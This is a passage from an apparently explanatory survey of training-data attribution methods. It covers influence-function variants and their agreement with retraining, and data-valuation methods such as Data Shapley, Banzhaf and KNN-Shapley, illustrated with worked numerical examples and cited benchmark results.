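Both estimates have the right sign, even though the training data are the same in both columns. Their sizes are inaccurate, and correcting for leverage only partly fixes this. Even with the exact change in the slope, the last step of the derivation gives a predicted fall of 3.13 in the error on the small doses, which was only 1.62 to begin with. This is because the evaluation loss is also curved, while the last step extrapolates it along a straight line. Computing the loss directly at the corrected slope gives the true effect.

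Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, extend the correction to other models. They replace $H$ with the Hessian of the loss on the remaining samples, which amounts to one Newton step: a jump to the lowest point of the quadratic curve that matches the loss at the current parameters. Squared error in a linear model is already quadratic, so for the fertiliser fields the jump lands exactly on the new slope. For logistic regression, a linear model that predicts probabilities, the correction is again a division by $1-h_i$. The leverage there is

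$$h_i = \hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i^\top H_\Sigma^{-1} x_i,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability and $H_\Sigma$ is the sum of the samples' Hessians instead of the mean.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this on images, emails and sound recordings, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training samples and refitting the model. The plain formula typically underestimated the effects, while the rescaled one was close. The difference was largest when the model had many parameters relative to the number of samples. One of the data sets, photographs of dogs and fish, had 2,048 input columns and only 1,800 samples. In another test, they added a photograph of a car with the label "truck", and the plain formula again underestimated the effect of removing it. The plain formula underestimates the effect most for outliers, because leverage is an outlier score.

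### Cheaper substitutes for the Hessian

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert in practice, so several methods avoid inverting it.

LiSSA finds the $v$ for which $Hv = \nabla L$ without writing down the Hessian $H$. It starts with $v = \nabla L$ and repeatedly replaces $v$ with $\nabla L + v - Hv$. It computes each product $Hv$ on a few random samples, which takes about as long as computing a few gradients. If $v$ converges, it is the solution. It does not always converge well, and *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the procedure tends to give inaccurate estimates.

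EK-FAC approximates each layer's part of the Hessian separately by combining two much smaller tables, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two tables have a million each. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

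DataInf inverts each sample's table, for which there is a simple formula, and then averages the inverses, whereas the exact formula averages the tables first and then inverts the average. The results differ. For example, the average of the inverses of 1 and 3 is 0.67, but the inverse of their average is 0.5. The error is smaller when a layer has few parameters, so DataInf suits fine-tuning methods that adjust only a small set of added weights.

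The most drastic option is to leave the Hessian out. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, call the result Inner Product because only the inner product of two gradients remains, $\nabla L^\top \nabla\ell(z)$. They argue that data cleaning mostly needs the sign of the removal effect, and that a training sample whose gradient points the same way as the validation gradient will usually help. They do not claim that the method recovers the size of the effect. They also use it with a measure of fairness or robustness in place of the validation loss.

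With a single parameter, the Hessian is a positive number, so leaving it out cannot change the sign of the estimate, but with two parameters it can. Suppose the evaluation gradient is (1, 1), a sample's gradient is (3, −1), and the loss curves a hundred times more sharply along the first parameter than along the second. The inner product is $3 - 1 = 2$, so the sample seems helpful. With curvatures of 100 and 1, the full formula gives $3/100 - 1 = -0.97$ before dividing by $N$, so the sample seems harmful. The sharp curvature from the other samples means that this sample barely moves the first parameter, so its large gradient there hardly matters. Yang and colleagues also warn that if a model has not trained for long enough, its validation gradient is too unstable to be a guide.

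### Following the training run

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, but developers often stop earlier, when the validation loss stops improving. Hara and colleagues therefore compare the actual run of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a hypothetical run that has the same starting parameters and batches but skips one sample every time it appears. The difference between the final parameters of the two runs is the sample's SGD-influence.

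Influence functions estimate a sample's effect on training without a second run. Suppose training uses the sample $z$ only once, in a batch of $b$ samples with step size $\eta$. Skipping it changes the parameters after that step by $\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(z)$. Each later step $t$ multiplies the difference by roughly $I - \eta H_t$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the Hessian on that step's batch. In a direction where $\eta H_t$ is 0.1, 12% of the difference is left after twenty more steps. If training uses the sample several times, the method adds up the contributions. It has to store the parameters from every step and then work backwards through them. To save storage and computation, it can go back through only the last pass over the data.

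TracIn is simpler. It saves a few checkpoints, copies of the model's parameters from different moments in training, and computes

$$\sum_{t} \eta_t\,\nabla L(\theta_t)^\top\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t).$$

Each term estimates how much a training step on $z$ lowered the evaluation loss at that step. The sum leaves out how later steps changed that gain. For this reason, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* that TracIn does not estimate the effect of leaving a sample out. They say that SGD-influence does, but is very slow, and that both methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent, while many developers train with other procedures such as Adam. Their own method, Diff-In, estimates how a sample's influence changes from one training step to the next and adds up the changes. *MAGIC* (2025) shows how to differentiate through the whole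 training run exactly. The derivative is then no longer approximate, but estimating the effect of removing a sample completely still requires extrapolating from it.

### Self-influence

All these estimates need an evaluation loss. Self-influence replaces it with the sample's own loss:

$$\frac1N\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

A high self-influence means that the model would do much worse on a sample if it had not trained on it. Mislabeled samples often have high self-influence because the rest of the data provide no evidence for the wrong label. The online essay *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* describes a test by Bae and colleagues on handwritten digits with 10% of the labels wrong. About 60% of the mislabeled samples were among the 10% of the data with the highest self-influence.

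For the fertiliser line, self-influence equals $2h_i e_i^2$, twice the leverage times the squared residual, and is closely related to Cook's distance. The ten-sack field that gave 4 tonnes scores 2.79, and the next highest field scores 0.60. These scores are the same whether the target is small doses or eight sacks, so no cut-off can be right for both.

When the harmful samples are mostly mislabeled, this weakness may not matter much. Yang and colleagues compared methods on photographs that people had labeled with real mistakes. In the three versions of one of the data sets, CIFAR-10N, between 9% and 40% of the labels are wrong. For each method they removed the 5% of training samples with the worst scores, retrained an image classifier, and measured its accuracy on test data:

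| Method | Treatment of the Hessian | Average over five data sets (%) | CIFAR-100N, 100 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | | 80.90 | 56.41 |
| LiSSA | repeated products | 82.05 | 59.24 |
| EK-FAC | two small tables per layer | 81.26 | 59.91 |
| DataInf | average of inverses | 81.78 | 58.40 |
| TracIn | left out, several checkpoints | 80.07 | 56.47 |
| Inner Product | left out | 82.27 | 60.59 |
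| Inner Product, five varied copies of the model | left out | 82.93 | 62.25 |
| Self-influence from gradients | left out | 82.45 | 61.99 |
| Self-influence from LiSSA | repeated products | 82.22 | 61.56 |

Self-influence did about as well as the validation-based scores. Inner Product did slightly better than the methods that approximate the Hessian, and it ran more than 100 times faster than LiSSA, EK-FAC and DataInf. Many of the differences were only a few tenths of a percentage point, about as much as the results varied between repetitions. Removing samples also did not always help. On the version of CIFAR-10N with the most wrong labels, cleaning with EK-FAC lowered the accuracy from 85.66% to 83.25%.

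A test on text produced a different ranking. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern, such as the pronoun in "the boy hurt himself". They kept the test sentences that only the model with the full data got right, and checked whether the ten training sentences with the highest scores contained the pattern. K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC, did best on all four patterns, and comparing gradients without the Hessian was consistently the weakest method. Even K-FAC's hit rate ranged from 86% for one pattern to 30% for the pattern in "the boy hurt himself", which an ordinary keyword search found every time. Many of the misses were related sentences, such as "the boy hurt his knee".

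Curvature seems to matter more in the test that picks ten sentences out of five million than in the test that finds wrong labels. A wrong label often produces a gradient that points against the validation gradient, so a crude comparison may be enough to find it. Picking the ten sentences requires a fine ranking among samples that all help a little.

### Which layers of a language model to use

Gradients for every parameter of a large language model take a lot of memory, so people often compute influence from only a few layers. *First is better than last for language data influence* (2022) recommended using the first layer, the word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers. It argued that the gradients of different samples largely cancel in later layers during training, so a large gradient there may have had little effect on the model.

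In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested this recommendation on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added wrong labels to the training data of eight language tasks, computed influence separately for different groups of layers, removed the 30% of samples with the lowest scores, and retrained. The amount of cancellation in a layer had little or no correlation with accuracy after cleaning. In the larger models, the early and middle attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, usually worked better than the embeddings. The final layer, which produces the answer, usually worked worst. For Mistral 7B, cleaning with the best layers gave 10 to 15% better accuracy than cleaning with the worst.

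On Llama-3.2 1B, however, no combination of layer and method did better than removing samples at random. Many of the mislabeled samples had scores at the helpful end of the ranking.

The method of combining the scores mattered as much as the choice of layer. Averaging lets a few very large scores dominate. Vitel and Chhabra instead use voting. In each layer, each validation sample casts $k$ votes against the training sample with the lowest score, $k-1$ against the next, and so on. With voting, TracIn on Mistral's final layer rose from twelfth place to joint first, so a ranking of layers holds only for a particular way of combining their scores.

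### How close the estimates come to retraining

Hara and colleagues checked the estimates against retraining on data sets of 200 training samples. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of samples that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The neural networks had two layers of eight units each.

| Data | Logistic regression: SGD-influence | Logistic regression: classical formula | Neural network: SGD-influence | Neural network: classical formula |
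|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

For logistic regression, SGD-influence ordered about 97% of the pairs correctly. For the networks, its accuracy was between 73% and 88%. The classical formula's accuracy for the networks fell to 64% on the digits, compared with 50% for random guessing.

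Convexity explains much of the gap. The loss of a logistic regression is convex, or bowl-shaped. With a little regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, it has a single lowest point, and retraining always leads there. The loss of a neural network has many low points, joined in places by flat valleys. Along a flat direction the curvature is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible but also shrinks the estimates. In the fertiliser example, where the mean Hessian is 52, setting $\lambda = 52$ would halve the predicted change in the slope.

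These problems damaged the reputation of influence functions in 2020. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) first tested a network trained on measurements of iris flowers, which was small enough for them to compute its Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a form of regularisation, but only 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The accuracy of the estimates also depended heavily on which test sample they chose. Since they used the exact Hessian, better approximations of it could not have solved the problem.

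Bae and colleagues replied that the comparison with retraining was the wrong test. They split the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, while the estimate starts from the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the old ones.
- If training stopped early, retraining also changes the model simply by training it for longer.
- The formula extrapolates along a straight line.
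- The solution for $H^{-1}\nabla L$ is only approximate.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch. The last two, which are errors in the calculation itself, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give an accurate answer to another question. They call that answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), and it is the set of parameters that minimises

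$$\frac1N\sum_i D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_{\hat\theta}(x_i)\big) \;-\; \epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for input $x_i$ and $D$ measures how far it is from the old output. In words, the trained model gets worse at the sample $z$ while its other outputs and its parameters stay as close as possible to what they were.

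Later work has partly accepted this. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) compares its estimates with the PBRF instead of retraining, and *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) takes from the debate the rule that researchers should separate the quantity they want from the approximation they use. In data cleaning, though, people want to know the result of retraining, because they will retrain on the cleaned data. A commenter on the online essay about influence functions objected that learning a sample and then unlearning it is not the same as never having learned it. The PBRF may still be good at finding mislabeled samples, as the test on digits suggests, but this does not show that removing those samples will improve the next model.

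### When retraining disagrees with itself

Retraining is also an unreliable standard. The starting parameters and the order of the samples are random, so two training runs on the same data give different models. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, computed influence scores for pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. On images of the digits 0 and 1, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.02 for influence functions and 0.04 for actual leave-one-out retraining, so a sample's score for one network barely predicted its score for the other.

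TracIn reached 0.78 in the same test, and comparing gradients by the angle between them reached 0.96. Stability alone does not make a method good, since a z-score does not depend on the starting parameters at all. The most stable methods were the worst at finding samples that an attacker had planted. K and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over several trained models. This made all the methods more stable, and TracIn with averaging was the best at finding the planted samples.

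Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer an explanation more favorable to influence functions. They treat a training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and ask how removing a sample changes that distribution. Removing one sample among thousands changes it very little compared with the differences between runs. Suppose the evaluation loss varies by 0.01 from run to run and the sample's average effect is 0.0001. Just bringing the standard error down to the size of the effect would take 20,000 runs with the sample and 20,000 without it. They call leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy". This fits the results of K and Søgaard, whose classifiers were 95 to 100% accurate and were probably hurt very little by the removal of any one sample.

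On this view, the removal effect is an average over training runs, which may miss other important effects. In a small regression example by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one sample hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs.

The influence function can also be derived without assuming a convex loss. The derivation starts from a method that differentiates through every step of training. The result of this method provably approaches the classical formula as training continues, except for a component along the flat directions of the loss. In a test on concrete strength data, the correlation between the two rose to about 90% late in training, and the flat component had almost no effect on the predictions. The proof requires step sizes that shrink over time and training that converges quickly enough to a local minimum, so it gives no guarantee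 when a developer stops training early.

### Groups of samples and the validation set

People who clean data remove many samples at once. The usual estimate of a group's effect is the sum of the estimates for its members, so the group with the worst total consists of the samples with the worst individual scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that this additivity comes from the linear approximation, and that the true effect need not be additive.

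The cooperative's two identical ten-sack fields, which each gave 4 tonnes, show how large the error can be. Removing both changes the slope by 0.507, but their plain influence estimates add up to only 0.066. Rescaling makes the estimate for each field alone exact, but the sum is still only 0.117 because each estimate assumes that the other field stays. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that their sums are accurate when different samples affect the model in nearly unrelated ways, but two copies of a sample affect it in the same way. A Newton step for the whole group would be exact here, but it needs a new Hessian inverse for every group. Mistakes that come in batches, such as a whole day of readings from a faulty sensor, are therefore harder to find with influence scores than isolated ones.

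The validation set can also make the estimates wrong, because the gradient that represents the task is computed from it. Suppose the four test fields with small doses each gained one tonne per sack, but a clerk recorded half of that. The influence estimate for the ten-sack field that gave 4 tonnes would change from −0.72 to +0.05, making a harmful sample look slightly helpful. A more accurate Hessian would not reveal the mistake. A correctly labeled validation set also produces misleading estimates if it represents the wrong fields.

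Vitel and Chhabra's voting scheme excludes validation samples that the model predicts wrongly. This offers some protection against wrong validation labels, but it also excludes the correctly labeled samples on which the model most needs to improve.

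## Data valuation: averaging a sample's effect over many training sets

Influence functions estimate, with little compute, the effect of removing one sample from the full training set. Even the exact effect, called the sample's leave-one-out value, can be misleading when the data contain duplicates. If a spam filter trains on two copies of a useful message, each copy has a leave-one-out value of zero because the other remains, so deleting every sample with a value of zero would remove both. Data valuation methods avoid this by averaging what a sample adds to many different training sets, including some that lack its duplicate.

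### The Shapley value

Most of these methods build on a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data and called the result Data Shapley. The players are the samples, and the winnings are the performance of the trained model. Write $D$ for the training set of $N$ samples and $V(S)$ for the performance, such as accuracy on a validation set, of a model trained only on the subset $S$. The Shapley value of the sample $z$ is

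$$\phi(z) = \frac1N \sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{z\}} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[V(S\cup\{z\}) - V(S)\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the change in performance from adding $z$ to one particular training set. The binomial coefficient is the number of subsets of the same size as that training set, so dividing by it gives every size from 0 to $N-1$ the same total weight. We can get the same value by adding the samples one at a time in a random order, noting how much the performance changes when $z$ is added, and averaging over all possible orders. Leave-one-out uses only the case in which $z$ is added last. As with the removal effect, a positive value means that the sample helps.

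The Shapley value is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Null player: a sample that never changes the performance has a value of zero.
- Symmetry: two samples that add the same amount to every training set have the same value.
- Linearity: if the performance is a sum of two measures, a sample's value is the sum of its values under each.
- Efficiency: the values of all samples add up to the performance with all the data minus the performance with none.

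Leave-one-out satisfies the first three conditions and fails only efficiency. Ghorbani and Zou listed only those three and wrote, incorrectly, that leave-one-out does not meet them. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) uses the name semivalues for all values that satisfy the first three, including leave-one-out. Efficiency matters when a company divides a payment among the people who supplied its data, but it matters much less in data cleaning, which needs only a ranking of the samples and a sensible cutoff for removing them.

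Suppose the spam filter has three training messages. Messages a and b are near-copies in English, and c is in Welsh. The filter's accuracy depends on which of them it trains on:

| Training set | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on English mail | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy on Welsh mail | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

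There are six orders in which the messages can join the training set. For English mail, they give these changes in accuracy:

| Order | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | +0.20 | 0 | −0.02 |
| a, c, b | +0.20 | +0.08 | −0.10 |
| b, a, c | 0 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| b, c, a | +0.08 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| c, a, b | +0.20 | +0.08 | −0.10 |
| c, b, a | +0.08 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.127 | +0.127 | −0.073 |
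| Leave-one-out | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.02 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.18, the full rise from 0.50 to 0.68. Leave-one-out gives a and b only 0.08 each, although removing both would cause a drop of 0.28.

For Welsh mail, c adds 0.10 in every order, and a and b add nothing. The value of c is now +0.10 and the values of a and b are zero, although the messages and their outlier scores have not changed.

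Linearity gives the values for a mailbox that receives both kinds of mail. The Shapley value of c is positive if more than 42% of the mail is Welsh, and the leave-one-out value is positive if more than 17% is. At a share of 30%, c has a Shapley value of −0.021, yet removing it lowers the filter's accuracy from 0.656 to 0.640. The Shapley value is negative because it also includes c's effect on training sets that nobody plans to use, such as the set containing only c. Averaging over many training sets solves the problem with duplicates, but the average can have a different sign from the effect of removing the sample from the actual data.

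### Estimating the values with many training runs

Three samples have eight subsets, and a thousand samples have $2^{1000}$, so nobody can train a model on each. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling orders, a procedure they call Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley:

1. Put the samples in a random order.
2. Train a model on the first sample, then on the first two, and so on. Credit each sample with the change in performance when it joins.
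3. Once the performance is within a small tolerance of the performance with all the data, stop training and credit the remaining samples with zero.
4. Repeat with new orders until the averages settle.

The procedure treats the model as a black box, so it works for any learner and any measure of performance. With a thousand samples, a single order can still require a thousand training runs. The truncation in step 3 avoids many of these runs, but it skips additions to nearly complete training sets, which are the most similar to removing one sample from the full data. For models trained by gradient descent, Ghorbani and Zou offer a faster version that passes through the data once, takes one step per sample, and credits the sample with the change in performance after its step. This assumes that a model after one pass is a fair substitute for a fully trained one. In *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*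 (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2024), the truncated procedure was too slow for the four data sets of the main experiments, so the comparison with it used smaller subsets.

The early results were about finding bad data. Ghorbani and Zou mislabeled a fifth of 3,000 messages and a tenth of each of two sets of 1,000 images, then trained a different kind of model on each set. When they inspected the samples from the lowest value upwards, the mislabeled ones turned up early in all three sets. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for the logistic regression model but was no better than random inspection for the other two. In another test, they added noise to a tenth of a set of dog and fish photographs. The more noise they added, the lower the average value of those photographs was compared with the clean ones.

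Low values also appeared where nothing was wrong with the records. For predicting colon cancer from the data of 22 British health centres, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Ghorbani and Zou suggest this is because age is the strongest sign of risk in the whole population, but the Nottingham patients who developed the disease did not differ significantly in age from those who did not. They also trained a model to recognise gender from photographs of faces, using a collection in which only 21% of the people were women, and computed the values on a target set with balanced gender and skin colour. Every photograph with a negative value showed a man. Most of the faces in the collection were men's, so an outlier detector would have been unlikely to flag them. Removing the negative samples and giving more weight to the valuable ones raised the accuracy on the target set from 84.1%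 to 91.5%.

For neural networks, the randomness of training makes the values much less reliable. Wang and Jia valued 20 small photographs, five of them mislabeled, in five runs that differed only in the random seed for training. The average rank correlation between runs was only about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value. They recommend the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset the same weight:

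$$\beta(z) = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{z\}}\big[V(S\cup\{z\}) - V(S)\big].$$

The Banzhaf value's rank correlation between runs was 0.856. Wang and Jia also prove that, among all semivalues, it tolerates the largest worst-case error in the performance scores before two clearly different samples swap ranks. For English mail, the Banzhaf values are 0.12 for samples a and b and −0.08 for sample c.

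The Banzhaf value also takes less computation to estimate. The user trains models on random subsets of the data, where each sample has a probability of one half of being included in any subset. A sample's estimated value is the average performance of the models trained with it minus that of the models trained without it. Every model contributes to the estimate for every sample, so the number of models needed for a given error grows only with the logarithm of $N$. Halving the permitted error still takes four times as many models. The method works with any learner. However, most subsets of a large data set contain about half of its samples, so a Banzhaf value mainly describes a sample's effect in a training set half the size of the real one.

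Stable values were not always good at finding mislabeled samples. Wang and Jia gave wrong labels to 10% of the samples in each of 13 data sets, then flagged the 10% with the lowest values. Using the Banzhaf value, they found more of the mislabeled samples than with the Shapley value on eight data sets and fewer on four. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, 22% of the samples flagged using the Banzhaf value were mislabeled, compared with 15% for the Shapley value and 10% for flagging at random.

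### KNN-Shapley and value inflation

A $K$-nearest-neighbours (KNN) classifier needs no training. It finds the $K$ training samples closest to a new input and lets their labels vote. This makes it possible to compute exact Shapley values without trying any subsets. For one validation sample with the label $y_v$, sort the training samples from nearest to farthest. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th nearest has the label $y_v$ and 0 if it does not. With the share of correct votes among the $K$ neighbours as the measure of performance, the values follow from the farthest sample inwards:

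$$\phi_N = \frac{m_N}{N}, \qquad \phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{m_i - m_{i+1}}{\max(K, i)}.$$

Sorting is the slowest step, taking time proportional to $N \log N$ for each validation sample. A training sample's full value is the sum of its values over all validation samples. The shortcut works only if every neighbour has an equal vote. If closer neighbours count for more, the exact algorithm takes time proportional to $N^K$, according to *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026).

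KNN-Shapley replaces the user's model with a KNN classifier. For images or text, the classifier can measure distances between samples' internal representations in a trained neural network, which makes it more similar to the user's model. Chhabra and colleagues object that KNN-Shapley's values are still not tailored to the user's model, or to goals such as fairness and robustness, and so cannot guarantee that the model will improve.

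A small case shows another problem. Take $K = 1$ and three training samples, of which the nearest and the farthest have the validation sample's label and the middle one does not:

| Training sample | Has the right label | KNN-Shapley | Calibrated KNN-Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | yes | +0.83 | +1 | +1 |
| Middle | no | −0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Farthest | yes | +0.33 | 0 | 0 |

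With all three samples present, only the nearest one determines the prediction. The farthest still gets a value of +0.33 because it would determine the prediction if it were the only training sample. This credit depends mostly on the label. *Online Class-Incremental Continual Learning with Adversarial Shapley Value* (2020) proves that, for a single validation sample, a training sample's KNN-Shapley value is positive exactly when their labels match, regardless of the distance between them.

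Over many validation samples, this credit can push the total for a harmful sample above zero. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) call this value inflation in *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value*. They sorted the 10,000 training samples of SST-2, a set of film reviews labeled as positive or negative, by KNN-Shapley value and split them into 20 equal groups. To test whether a group was harmful, they removed it and measured the accuracy of a KNN classifier that used the remaining samples. Accuracy was 72.7% with all the data and 81.6% without the 1,452 samples that had negative values. It rose to 89.8% when they also removed 4,548 samples that had positive values but were in the harmful range. Zero was therefore the wrong cutoff, although testing groups does not show that each of those 4,548 samples was harmful by itself.

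Their remedy, calibrated KNN-Shapley, leaves out the small training sets that cause the inflation. This makes the values more useful for cleaning because the remaining sets are more like the full one. At the default setting, only the $2K$ training samples nearest to a validation sample can get a nonzero value. In the small case above, this gives exactly the leave-one-out values. Across nine data sets, a KNN classifier had an average accuracy of 82.9% with all the data, 86.5% after removing samples with negative KNN-Shapley values, and 89.6% after removing those with negative calibrated values.

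### Data Shapley in one training run

The methods described so far either train many models or replace the model with a simpler one. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) instead computes values while the real model trains. It treats each step of stochastic gradient descent as a game in which the players are the samples in that step's batch and the payoff is the decrease in validation loss. A sample's total value is the sum of its values over all steps.

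One step changes the model so little that a straight line approximates the change in loss well. The contributions of the samples in a batch then simply add up, so no averaging over subsets is necessary. The result is TracIn's formula, with a term for every step whose batch includes the sample in place of a few checkpoints. A more accurate version also includes the curvature of the validation loss, $H_t$, and subtracts

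$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)^\top H_t \sum_{z_j \in B_t} \nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_t)$$

at each step $t$, where $B_t$ is the batch, $\theta_t$ the parameters and $\eta_t$ the step size. If the batch contains several copies of $z$, the sum is larger and each copy gets less credit.

The inner product of two samples' gradients can be computed without calculating a separate gradient for every sample, which would make training many times slower. For each layer of a network, it is the product of two smaller inner products, one between the layer's inputs and one between the gradients at its outputs. Ordinary training already computes these inputs and output gradients. With enough memory, the simple version takes about as long as normal training, and the version with curvature takes about twice as long.

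Like TracIn, the method assumes plain stochastic gradient descent and leaves out how later steps change a sample's immediate effect. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that the method does not extend directly to Adam. The validation data must also be available before training starts.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with about 10 billion tokens (word fragments) from the Pile, a public collection of text that had already been filtered several times. About 16% of the texts had negative values. A new model trained without them reached the same test loss in around 25% fewer steps. Many of the removed texts were low quality, but some may have had negative values only because they came from different subject areas than the validation texts.

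The values also changed during training. When the validation text was about mathematics, ordinary web pages helped for the first few steps, while the model was learning basic grammar and vocabulary. Their value soon became negative and then approached zero. The same text can therefore help a model early in training and harm it later, even if the validation text doesn't change.

### When the values do not pick good data

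People who want a smaller training set usually keep the samples with the highest values. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that, without further assumptions, this can be no better than choosing at random, because the values of $N$ samples cannot contain all the information in the performance of their $2^N$ subsets.

The paper gives an example with three data suppliers and a validation set with equal parts of three kinds of data, A, B and C. If each supplier has a different kind, training on the data from any two suppliers gives an accuracy of 2/3. If suppliers 1 and 2 both have A and B, and supplier 3 has C, combining suppliers 1 and 2 still gives 2/3, but combining suppliers 1 and 3 gives 1. Every supplier has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, so the values do not show which suppliers to combine. The same proof covers leave-one-out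 and the Banzhaf value.

Data Shapley works when the data are a mixture of good and bad samples, and replacing a bad sample with a good one never lowers performance. If there are k good samples, the k samples with the highest values then form the best training set of size k. In experiments with logistic regression, selection by Shapley value did about as well as random selection on clean data. When many labels were wrong, it equalled or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. The early successes with mislabeled data came from this favourable case, in which outlier scores and self-influence are also most likely to work.

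Users can check in advance whether Shapley values are likely to select a good training subset. If each sample can be given a fixed score so that a training set's performance depends only on its total score and rises with it, the samples with the highest Shapley values always form the best subset. Estimating Shapley values already involves measuring the performance of thousands of subsets, so users can test this condition by fitting scores to those measurements. A good fit suggests that selecting by Shapley value will work well, but the outcome is hard to predict if the fit is poor.

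Before computing any values, the user must also choose a measure of performance. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, computed values for the same samples by accuracy and by the F1 score, which combines how many of the positive cases a classifier finds with how many of its positive answers are right. Both are standard for the same job. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

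| Data set | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

On the credit data, the samples that the Shapley value ranks high for accuracy tend to rank low for F1. The Banzhaf value was more consistent on most data sets, but not on Pol. If different models score well on accuracy and F1, a sample can raise one score and lower the other, so these disagreements do not mean that the values are wrong.

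Some of the choices have nothing to do with what the user wants from the final model. Diehl and Wilson (2025) point out in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that a regression with 100 input columns has no unique solution for fewer than 100 samples, yet the Shapley value needs a performance score for those small training sets too. An analyst might switch to a simpler model for these sets or treat them as useless. In the spam filter example, if a single message counts as too little data, so that the filter's score stays at 0.50 until it has two, the Shapley value of c for English mail changes from −0.073 to +0.027. Yet the filter trained on all three messages is unchanged, and removing c still improves it.

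In Diehl and Wilson's experiments, such choices moved between 2% and 5% of the samples into or out of the lowest tenth, and so determined whether a cleaning rule would delete them. Leave-one-out avoids the problem with small training sets because it uses only the full set and sets with one sample missing. Taking the square root of the mean squared error can also reorder the Shapley values, but it does not change the leave-one-out ranking. Someone who pays data suppliers may have good reasons to average over small training sets, but someone cleaning a large data set has fewer, because the cleaned data will not be small.

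### LAVA: valuing data before choosing a model

A company that buys data often has to decide what the data is worth before anyone has chosen a model. *LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to value samples without a learner. It rates each sample by whether it brings the training data closer to validation data from the target.

The measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance. Imagine the training data as piles of earth, one pile per sample, and the validation data as holes to fill. The distance is the lowest total cost of moving the earth into the holes, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance it travels. LAVA defines the distance between a training sample $(x_t, y_t)$ and a validation sample $(x_v, y_v)$ as

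$$d(x_t, x_v) + c\,W\big(\mu_t(\cdot\mid y_t),\, \mu_v(\cdot\mid y_v)\big).$$

The first term compares the two inputs. The second compares their labels by measuring how far all training inputs with the label $y_t$ are from all validation inputs with the label $y_v$. The number $c$ sets how much the labels count. A photograph of a cat with the label "dog" therefore has to be moved far, because it differs from validation photographs of cats in its label and from those of dogs in its input.

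Just and colleagues prove that a model's validation loss is at most

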